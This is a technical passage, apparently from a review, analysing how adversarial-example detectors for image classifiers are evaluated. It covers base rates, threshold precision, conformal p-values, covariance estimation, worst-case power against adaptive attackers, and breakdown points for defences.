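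An attack designed to evade the Bayesian detector reduced its AUC on CIFAR-10 to 0.893, which the paper calls "not bad". At a 1% false positive rate, however, it detected 0.2% of adversarial images, less than the 1% that flagging images at random would have detected.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose one input in 1,000 is adversarial. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are adversarial and 99,900 are natural, so a 1% false positive rate produces 999 false alarms. With the detection rates for Carlini–Wagner, the flagged inputs would be:

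| Detector | Adversarial inputs flagged | Natural inputs flagged | Adversarial share of flagged inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 6.8 | 999 | 0.7% |
| Neighbour test | 30.9 | 999 | 3.0% |
| Noise test | 59.1 | 999 | 5.6% |
| A detector that misses nothing | 100 | 999 | 9.1% |

Against projected gradient descent, the share would be 1.9% for the neighbour test and 0.2% for kernel density. Even if a detector caught every attack, ten of every eleven inputs it flagged would be false alarms.

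This problem is hard to see in test sets because they usually contain far more adversarial examples. Yang and colleagues, for instance, used equal numbers of adversarial and natural images. With that mix, 97% of the inputs flagged by the neighbour test would be adversarial, as would 87% of those flagged by kernel density.

A flag multiplies the odds of an attack by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. For the neighbour test, this factor is 30.9, which raises the odds from 1 to 999 to about 1 to 32. If the true positive rate stayed at 30.9%, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.03% for half of the flagged inputs to be adversarial.

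Raghuram and colleagues chose average precision over the full AUC because the AUC tends to look too good when anomalies are very rare. But average precision depends on the share of adversarial examples in the test set, so values from test sets with different shares are not comparable.

Some false alarms could still be useful because they may be natural images that the network misclassifies. However, the detection rates do not measure how many of these misclassified images a detector would flag.

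### How precise a 1% threshold is

With 1,000 natural test images, the ten that the detector rates most suspicious determine the threshold for a 1% false positive rate. The standard error of that rate is √(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000), or about 0.3 percentage points.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the exact distribution of the true false positive rate when a defender uses n natural images to set a threshold for a target rate α. It is a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. For 1,000 images and a target of 1%, the parameters are 10 and 991. The true rate then has a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points and a 90% chance of lying between about 0.5% and 1.6%. With 10,000 images, the standard deviation is 0.1 points.

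An error in the threshold also changes the detection rate, especially where the ROC curve is steep. Between false positive rates of 1% and 5%, kernel density's detection rate against Carlini–Wagner rises by about ten percentage points for each extra point of false positives. An error of 0.3 points in the false positive rate could therefore change its 6.8% detection rate by about three points.

The same calculation helps judge small differences between detectors. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, Yang and colleagues detected 57% of adversarial examples with the Mahalanobis score and 55% with local intrinsic dimensionality, both at 1% false positives. That difference is well within the error. On DenseNet, the gap between 48% for the Mahalanobis score and 33% for ML-LOO is probably real.

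Much stricter thresholds take far more data to evaluate. At a false positive rate of 0.03%, it would take about 32,000 natural images to get ten false positives, but the CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000.

Li and colleagues do not make clear how many natural images they used to set the thresholds in their table. They write that they removed all correctly classified samples before computing the rates, which probably refers only to attacked images. If they also removed correctly classified natural images, only about 530 of the 8,000 test images would remain, and about five of those would determine the 1% threshold.

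### Tuning on known attacks

A defender can also choose the threshold that best separates natural inputs from examples of a known attack, but the false positive rate then depends on which attack they use. Suppose a statistic has a standard normal distribution for natural inputs, and the known attack raises its mean to 4. With equal numbers of natural and adversarial inputs, the threshold with the fewest errors is 2, which flags 2.3% of natural inputs. If the attack raised the mean only to 2, the best threshold would be 1, which would flag 15.9%.

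A threshold based only on natural inputs avoids this. Setting it at 2.33 flags 1% of natural inputs whatever the attack, and detects 95% of examples from the stronger attack and 37% from the weaker one.

Training on known attacks affects the statistic as well as the threshold. The Bayesian detector's layers were chosen separately for each attack on CIFAR-10: layers 4 and 7 for Carlini–Wagner, and layers 39, 42 and 43 for projected gradient descent. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect could not choose layers this way.

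*Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection* (2019) reports scores, apparently AUCs in percent, for a local intrinsic dimensionality detector trained on fast gradient sign examples. On CIFAR-10, the detector scored 89.26 on that attack but 66.05 on Carlini–Wagner. On MNIST, the corresponding scores were 91.18 and 29.05. Ma and colleagues had found much better transfer on CIFAR-10, with an AUC of 0.933 for almost the same combination of attacks.

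### Conformal p-values

Conformal p-values turn any detection statistic into a p-value using only natural data. The defender sets aside n natural calibration images that played no part in building the statistic. If a higher score is more suspicious, the p-value of a new input is

p = (1 + number of calibration images that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

Suppose the calibration scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and a new input scores 5. Counting the new input, two of the six scores are at least 5, so the p-value is 2/6, or 0.33. With 999 calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1000, or 0.001.

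If the new input is natural, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores. The probability that its p-value is 0.01 or less is therefore at most 1%, whatever the distribution of scores. This bound requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration images and the new input would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. The bound fails if natural inputs change after calibration. For example, Zhou and colleagues' test raised too many false alarms on newer photographs.

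The 1% is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the rate for one defender's set may be higher. Bates and colleagues therefore adjust the p-values so that, with 90% probability, they are valid at every threshold for the calibration set in use. With 1,000 calibration images, one version of the adjustment raises a p-value from 0.025 to 0.0377 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046.

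Conformal p-values can also limit the share of false alarms among flagged inputs when attacks are rare. Given the p-values of m inputs, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest p-value is at most rα/m, and flags the r inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that, with conformal p-values, the average share of natural inputs among those flagged is at most α, counting the share as zero when the procedure flags nothing.

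This control can leave a detector with very little power. Suppose a defender tests 1,000 inputs with α = 10% and 1,000 calibration images. The smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, so the procedure flags nothing unless at least ten inputs reach the required level. A single adversarial example among the 1,000 inputs would go undetected even if it scored far higher than every natural image. With 9,999 calibration images, the smallest possible p-value would be 0.0001, just low enough to flag it.

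Tests that combine p-values from a whole batch need a correction, because all the p-values depend on the same calibration images. Bates and colleagues show that, in large samples with three times as many test inputs as calibration images, the uncorrected Fisher's method has a false-alarm rate of 20.5% instead of the nominal 5%.

A detector can have valid p-values and still miss most attacks. A statistic that assigned every input a random number would have valid p-values but would flag adversarial and natural inputs equally often. With conformal p-values, a kernel density detector would keep false alarms at about 1% but miss about 98% of the projected gradient descent examples in Li and colleagues' comparison.

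### The same statistic in different studies

Published AUCs for kernel density detectors against Carlini–Wagner on CIFAR-10 range from 0.559 to 0.945:

| Study | Network | Score | Non-adversarial images | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | ResNet | Density and confidence | Natural and noisy | 0.559 |
| Yang and colleagues | ResNet | Density and dropout | Natural | 0.623 |
| Yang and colleagues | DenseNet | Density and dropout | Natural | 0.679 |
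| Feinman and colleagues | Plain convolutional network | Density and dropout | Natural and noisy | 0.92 |
| Ma and colleagues | Plain convolutional network | Density and dropout | Natural and noisy | 0.938 |
| Li and colleagues | VGG-16 | Density | Natural | 0.945 |

The type of network may explain much of the difference. The three lowest values come from ResNets and a DenseNet, which have connections that skip layers, and the three highest come from networks without them. Carlini and Wagner also used a ResNet when they found that kernel density failed on CIFAR-10. But against projected gradient descent, the AUC was lower on VGG-16 (0.791) than on Yang and colleagues' ResNet (0.834) or DenseNet (0.955), so VGG-16 is not easier to protect in general.

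The attack settings differ too, and the Bayesian network paper describes its own inconsistently. Its main text gives the L∞ distance for the Carlini–Wagner attack, but its appendix gives L₂. The appendix also gives a limit of 100 iterations for the attack.

The studies also differ in supervision and in which images they keep. Li and colleagues trained their kernel density detector, a logistic regression, on natural and adversarial images. Yang and colleagues do not include the density detector in their list of detectors trained on adversarial examples. They made adversarial examples only from images that the network had classified correctly.

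Comparing 0.623 with 0.945 therefore can't show the effect of the network or of adding dropout uncertainty. Yang and colleagues' ResNet and DenseNet results are a fairer comparison of networks, because the dataset, attack and detector are the same. The studies that disagree most about the AUC report closer detection rates at strict thresholds. At a 1% false positive rate, the density detector caught 1% of adversarial examples on ResNet, 6% on DenseNet and 6.8% on VGG-16.

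The noise test shows a larger disagreement at strict thresholds. Roth and colleagues detected 95.0% of projected gradient descent examples on a seven-layer network, with 0.8% false positives. Li and colleagues detected 5.9% at a 1% false positive rate, with a slightly smaller budget. They detected 81.9% at a 5% false positive rate, so a small difference in how the two studies set the threshold may explain part of the gap. Roth and colleagues also used a separate threshold for each pair of classes, which is difficult to represent with a single ROC curve.

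Rankings of detectors can also reverse between studies. *Effective and Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples via Benford-Fourier Coefficients* (2020) reports 82.8 for density with dropout and 48.4 for the Mahalanobis score against Carlini–Wagner on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues had found the Mahalanobis score far better. The two studies may use different measures, but that would not explain the reversal.

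Detectors are easiest to compare when one study tests them on the same network, attack and images, provided they had similar training data. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the density and dimensionality detectors had an advantage because they trained on adversarial examples. The noise and neighbour tests did not need these examples and still had higher AUCs on CIFAR-10.

That result does not carry over to larger images. *Adversarial Examples Detection with Bayesian Neural Network* also tested the detectors on a 143-class subset of ImageNet, but Li and colleagues' review leaves out this test. At a 1% false positive rate, kernel density detected 93.0% of projected gradient descent examples, local intrinsic dimensionality 82.9%, the neighbour test 2.8% and the noise test 1.0%. The paper left out the Mahalanobis score because the neighbour test had outperformed it in Raghuram and colleagues'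 experiments, but those experiments did not use ImageNet.

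## Statistical problems still to be solved, and their use in attack and defence

Li and colleagues call research on the statistical properties of adversarial examples sparse, but they don't explain why. One reason is that most researchers who measured these properties wanted to build a detector. A detector needs a score that separates clean inputs from adversarial ones, and the score's AUC leaves out most of what a statistician would want to know about the two groups. For example, if a score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and an attack raises its mean from 0 to 1, the AUC is 0.76. The AUC is also 0.76 if the score is exponentially distributed and the attack multiplies its mean by 3.17.

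Tanay and Griffin, Gilmer and colleagues, and Ilyas and colleagues are exceptions, because they wanted to explain adversarial examples rather than detect them. But the pattern continues. In 2025, Wang and colleagues found a shift in the means and standard deviations of feature maps and used it to build a defence in the same paper.

The evidence also comes largely from a few small image collections. Li and colleagues compared detectors only on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and even these two gave different rankings. The table shows the share of fast gradient sign examples detected at a 1% false positive rate:

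| Detector | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 13.6% | 42.1% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 38.5% | 15.2% |
| Noise test | 22.4% | 89.8% |
| Neighbour test | 69.8% | 88.5% |

Local intrinsic dimensionality came second on CIFAR-10 and last on MNIST. This reason is weaker now that Roth and colleagues have tested their detector on ImageNet and recent work on prompts uses dozens of datasets.

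Researchers haven't agreed on a quantity to estimate. One candidate is the average distance that successful attacks move a hidden-layer output, for a stated network, layer, attack and budget. Published studies measure different things, so their results can seem to conflict when they don't. An example is whether attacks spread outputs out, where the findings of Kamoi and Kobayashi seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues.

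Finally, the shortage of work may be partly due to descriptive findings losing credibility when the defences built on them failed. Li and colleagues write that new defences were very often "soon beaten by newer attack methods". But evading a detector doesn't refute the measurements behind it. Researchers still use the Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution images and have begun applying local intrinsic dimensionality to prompts.

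### An original and its adversarial version

Most detection studies compare natural images as a group with adversarial images as a group. Anyone who runs an attack has more information, because they have both versions of every image. Let h(X) be the hidden-layer output for a natural image and h(X′) the output for its adversarial version. An open problem is to estimate the joint distribution of h(X) and h(X′), which describes where an attack moves an output from each starting point.

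Suppose a hidden unit's output has the same mean and the same variance σ² in both groups, and its outputs for the two versions of an image have a correlation of ρ. The average squared movement is then 2σ²(1 − ρ). This is 0.2σ² when ρ = 0.9 and 4σ² when ρ = −1, although the group means and variances are the same in both cases. The stronger attack on cats and dogs, which swapped outputs of 0 and 10, has a correlation of −1.

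Knowing this joint distribution would not help a defender detect that attack. If an attacker alters 1% of inputs, an output of 10 still comes from an unaltered dog input 99% of the time. But if the defender learned in some other way that an input was adversarial, they could work out that its original output was 0 and correct the label to "cat".

The nearest standard tool is multivariate regression, which would predict a layer's outputs for the original image, h(X), from its outputs for the adversarial image, h(X′). A good solution would predict the original outputs of new images better than a simple guess based on the predicted class, including for a second network or attack. But the data are limited, since the CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, while the covariance matrix for a 512-unit layer's 1,024 original and adversarial outputs has 524,800 distinct entries.

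Bayesian statisticians have worked on a similar problem for inputs rather than hidden-layer outputs. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) distinguishes the original input X from the possibly attacked input X′. A classifier that ignores attacks treats the observed input x′ as an original and uses P(y | X = x′). A classifier that allows for attacks uses P(y | X′ = x′), which accounts for all the originals that could have led to x′.

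Suppose 40% of emails are spam, and a certain friendly word appears in 5% of spam and 50% of legitimate email. Spammers add the word to 80% of the spam that lacks it. An email arrives that contains the word:

- A classifier that ignores attacks compares 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 for spam with 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for legitimate email, and puts the probability of spam at 6%.
- A classifier that allows for attacks raises the spam figure to 0.4 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8) = 0.324, which makes the probability of spam 52%.

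The same numbers give a 49% probability that the original email did not contain the word. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020; published in *Statistical Science* in 2024) draws samples from this distribution of possible originals instead of listing every one.

Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, report a test of this approach on real emails. When an attacker added one word typical of legitimate email to each spam email, a standard classifier's accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1%, and the share of spam it missed rose from 19% to 50%. A classifier that allowed for the attack was 91.9% accurate and missed 17.7% of the spam.

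The false positive rate they give for the standard classifier, 0.680, must be a misprint. A classifier that mislabels 68% of legitimate emails and 19% of spam can't be 88.6% accurate, whatever the proportion of spam. A rate of 0.068 would fit the reported accuracies if 38% to 40% of the emails were spam.

An altered photograph has an enormous number of possible originals, compared with only a few for an email with one added word. Applying the method to hidden layers would also require a model of how an attack on the input changes the layers' outputs. Nobody has estimated this joint distribution. *A framework for robustifying linear regression models against adversarial manipulations* (Arce, Lopez Amado and colleagues, 2024) deals with altered inputs in linear regression, which has no hidden layers.

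### Covariance with few images per class

The Mahalanobis score uses the inverse of a covariance matrix, so it is most sensitive to errors in the smallest variances. The open problem is how to estimate a separate covariance matrix for each class when the layer has nearly as many units as the class has images. For example, ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, and the layer of SwinV2-B that Müller and Hein studied has 1,024 units.

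Suppose the outputs are Gaussian with a true variance of 1 in every direction. With p units and n images, random matrix theory predicts that the estimated variances along the principal components will range from about (1 − √(p/n))² to (1 + √(p/n))². For 1,024 units and 1,280 images, that is 0.011 to 3.59. In the worst direction, the score would weight a movement about 90 times too heavily. The average squared distance from the class mean would be 1,024 for the training images but about 5,140 for new natural images, so a threshold based on the training images would flag nearly every new image.

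The problem is milder on CIFAR-10. With 512 units and 5,000 images per class, new natural images would have an average squared distance of about 570, compared with 512 for the training images. An attack that raises the standard deviation by 10% in every direction would increase the average by 108, so the gap of 58 is still more than half the size of the attack's effect. Lee and colleagues reduce the gap to about 5 by estimating one shared covariance matrix from all 50,000 images, but they have to assume that every class has the same covariance.

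Shrinkage is the nearest tool. It replaces the estimated matrix S with

(1 − λ)S + λvI,

where v is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2 and v = 1, an estimated variance of 0.011 becomes 0.209, which is closer to the true value of 1.

But shrinkage raises small variances whether they are small by chance or truly small. If the variance in some direction is correctly estimated as 0.01, shrinkage raises the estimate to 0.208. A shift of 0.5 then adds only 1.2 to the squared distance instead of 25. Kamoi and Kobayashi's results suggest that the score relies mainly on such directions, so shrinkage could remove much of the signal along with the error.

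The usual choice of λ minimises the average error over the whole matrix, but a detector needs an estimator that keeps the error in the distance small even in low-variance directions. This estimator would also have to improve detection of new adversarial images at a fixed false positive rate. The Bayesian work on adversarial classification doesn't address this problem because it models the inputs.

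### An attacker who moves second

A standard power calculation uses an alternative fixed in advance, but an attacker who knows the test can choose the alternative afterwards. Let 𝒬 be the set of all distributions of adversarial examples that an attacker can produce within the budget. The problem is to find the test with the highest worst-case power over 𝒬, among all tests with a false positive rate of at most α.

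Suppose a detector uses two independent statistics, each with a standard normal distribution for natural inputs. A successful attack has to raise their means by a total of 3, but the attacker can divide this between them. The table shows the power of three tests at a 5% false positive rate:

| Increase in each mean | First statistic only | Either statistic is high | Sum of the statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
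| 3 and 0 | 91% | 86% | 68% |
| 0 and 3 | 5% | 86% | 68% |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 44% | 54% | 68% |

An attacker who sees the test will choose the row with the lowest power. Testing only the first statistic then detects 5% of attacks, testing whether either statistic is high detects 54%, and testing their sum detects 68%. No test can guarantee more than 68% here. Minimax theory is the nearest tool for finding the test with the highest guaranteed power. The method is to identify the least favourable alternative, which here is the equal split, and build the best test against it.

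Nobody knows what 𝒬 contains for a real network. If it includes a distribution identical to the natural one, no test can have a worst-case power above its false positive rate. Kaya and colleagues' attack on all layers came close to this for their network. A proven lower limit on a test's power against every attack within a stated budget would answer the question, as would a proof that an undetectable attack exists. Tramèr's reduction implies that achieving a high lower limit for detecting single inputs would be almost as hard as robust classification.

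Game theory offers another way to model an attacker who moves second, but it usually assumes that the defender knows the attacker's goals and beliefs. Rios Insua and colleagues consider this unrealistic in security, where attackers hide such information. In their alternative, adversarial risk analysis, the defender works in these steps:

1. They put a probability distribution on the attacker's goals and beliefs.
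2. For each possible defence d, they draw many attackers from this distribution and compute each one's best attack.
3. They use the share of attackers who choose attack a as the probability p(a | d).
4. They choose the defence with the highest expected utility, averaged over these attacks.

In the example, a defender might expect 80% of attackers who see the "either" test to split the increase evenly and the rest to put it all on one statistic. The "either" test's expected power is then 61%, and testing the sum is better. If the defender expects only 20% to split it evenly, the expected power is 79%, and the "either" test is better.

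Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2023) published a version of this work in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*. Their approach is statisticians' most direct attempt to deal with an attacker who acts after the defender. It is useful when the defender knows something about likely attackers, but it gives no guarantee against an attacker the defender considered improbable.

*Adversarial Interpretation of Bayesian Inference* shows that Bayesian inference corresponds to a game against an adversary who alters the likelihood or loss function, with the prior as the adversary's cost. That adversary doesn't change inputs after seeing a test, so the result doesn't solve this problem.

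### A breakdown point for defences

Li and colleagues propose giving each defence a robustness score similar to the breakdown point in robust statistics. An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest share of the data that, if replaced, can move the estimate arbitrarily far.

The values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a mean and a median of 3. Replacing the 5 with 1,000,000 raises the mean to 200,002 but leaves the median at 3. An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest fraction of values that must be replaced to move it arbitrarily far. Replacing one value is enough for the mean, so its breakdown point is 1/5 here and 1/n for n values, which approaches zero as the sample grows. The median stays between 1 and 5 if any two of the five values are replaced, but replacing three can move it arbitrarily far, so its breakdown point is 3/5 here and approaches 1/2 in large samples.

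The breakdown point needs a different definition for defences against adversarial examples. The usual definition allows unlimited changes to some of the data and asks when the error can grow without limit. An image attack makes limited changes to every input, and a classifier's error is bounded. A natural counterpart would be the smallest perturbation budget at which some attack reduces accuracy to the level of guessing, which is 10% with ten balanced classes.

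Li and colleagues' results for an undefended MNIST network show how this score would depend on the attack:

| Budget | Accuracy, fast gradient sign | Accuracy, projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.58% | 98.58% |
| 0.1 | 75.98% | 69.42% |
| 0.2 | 17.66% | 6.47% |
| 0.3 | 2.63% | 0.02% |

The breakdown budget would be between 0.2 and 0.3 under the one-step attack but between 0.1 and 0.2 under projected gradient descent, so experiments of this kind only set an upper limit. The breakdown point of the median, by contrast, comes from a proof that covers every possible replacement. An answer for defences would also need a proven lower limit close enough to the upper limit to be informative.

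The score would also have to account for accuracy on natural inputs, because a classifier that labels every image "cat" never gets worse under attack. In robust statistics, an estimator that always answers 3 likewise never breaks down, so statisticians exclude it by requiring the estimate to move with the data. For a classifier, one could report natural accuracy alongside the score, or define breakdown as losing half of that accuracy.

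Li and colleagues expect robustness to have several definitions, one for each type of attack, and would trust a defence that scores well on many of them. Separate definitions distinguish a small change to every pixel from a large printed patch. But high scores against every known type of attack would not show that a defence works against a new type.

Recent theory offers some guarantees for training methods, though not a score. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation*, Xie and Huo (2024) studied generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression. They derived the distribution that the estimated coefficients approach in large samples when training allows every input to change by a limited amount. If a coefficient's true value is zero, this distribution can give a positive probability to an estimate of exactly zero.

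A penalty on absolute values shows how this can happen. Suppose the unpenalised estimate is z, and the penalised estimate is the b that minimises ½(b − z)² + |b|. The penalised estimate is exactly 0 if z is between −1 and 1, which happens 68% of the time when z has a standard normal distribution. The penalty also causes bias. For example, a z of 3 gives an estimate of 2.

Xie and Huo propose a two-step version called adaptive adversarial training. In large samples, it identifies the nonzero coefficients and removes the bias. Their results describe the fitted model rather than the adversarial examples, so they are relevant to the search for guarantees but do not address the hidden-layer problems. The results are consistent with Lunk and colleagues' theory that adversarial training favours sparse gradients.

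### Statistical ideas in attacks and defences

Li and colleagues cite an attack and a defence as successful uses of statistics. The attack, by Chen and colleagues, borrows the elastic net from regression, which combines a penalty on squared coefficients with one on absolute coefficients. Li and colleagues write it as

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + β‖δ‖₁ + c · g(x₀ + δ),

where ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute pixel changes. The other two terms are the distance and misclassification penalties of the Carlini–Wagner attack.

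The absolute penalty removes small changes altogether. Suppose that, near the original image, changing a pixel by δ benefits the attack by sδ, so the attack minimises δ² + β|δ| − sδ for each pixel. For pixels with s = 0.50, 0.10 and 0.04, the changes are 0.25, 0.05 and 0.02 without the absolute penalty, and 0.22, 0.02 and 0 with β = 0.06. According to Li and colleagues, the elastic-net attack can produce examples that transfer better between networks and can complement adversarial training.

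The defence is the ER-Classifier, built by a group that includes three people who also wrote the review. An encoder network compresses each image to a short vector, called the embedding, which a second network classifies. To choose the embedding's length, the group estimated the intrinsic dimension of the data with a method by Levina and Bickel. Ma and colleagues' local estimate uses nearly the same formula. If the estimate were 12, for example, the embedding would need about 12 numbers instead of the hundreds in a typical hidden layer, so an attack would have fewer spare directions to use.

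During training, a third network tries to distinguish the embeddings from random samples of a chosen distribution, and the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable. Li and colleagues expect this to move adversarial examples back towards the natural data. Matching the overall distribution doesn't guarantee that, because the embedding of an altered cat image could lie among those of dogs and still be typical of the distribution.

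In Li and colleagues' comparison of defences, the ER-Classifier was the most accurate without an attack. Under projected gradient descent attacks, an adversarial training method called TRADES and a method that adds random noise were more accurate than it on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues report that the ER-Classifier combined with adversarial training beat both TRADES and ordinary adversarial training.

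The elastic net and the dimension estimate show that statistical tools are useful in this field, but neither began with a discovery about the distribution of adversarial examples. The elastic net came from regression, and the dimension estimate describes the data rather than the attack. The noise test of Roth and colleagues is a better example of a finding that led to a method, since it came from observing how adversarial examples behave under noise.

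Square attack, which needs only the network's class scores, is another. Li and colleagues write that its creators studied the properties of adversarial perturbations and used them in the attack. On 300 MNIST images, it reduced accuracy from 99.33% to 16.67% within 500 iterations, while an older attack called ZOO, which estimates gradients from the scores, reduced it only to 99.00%. On CIFAR-10, the two attacks reduced accuracy from 93.67% to 54.33% and 76.67%. (An iteration may not use the same number of queries in both attacks.)

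Many real systems reveal only the predicted label and limit the number of queries. Li and colleagues suggest treating an attack on such a system as sequential design, the branch of statistics that uses earlier results to choose the next measurement. Each query is a design point, and the attacker tries to learn the shape of the decision boundary from as few queries as possible.

Suppose two images have different labels and the label changes once along the line between them. Ten evenly spaced queries locate the change to within 1/11 of the distance, but ten queries that each test the midpoint of the remaining interval locate it to within 1/1,024. A similar search is harder in thousands of dimensions, where the boundary can curve and the nearest point on it could lie in any direction. Li and colleagues compared three attacks that use only labels. The two that treat the search as an optimisation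 problem needed far fewer queries than the one based on a random walk to reach the same distance from the original image.
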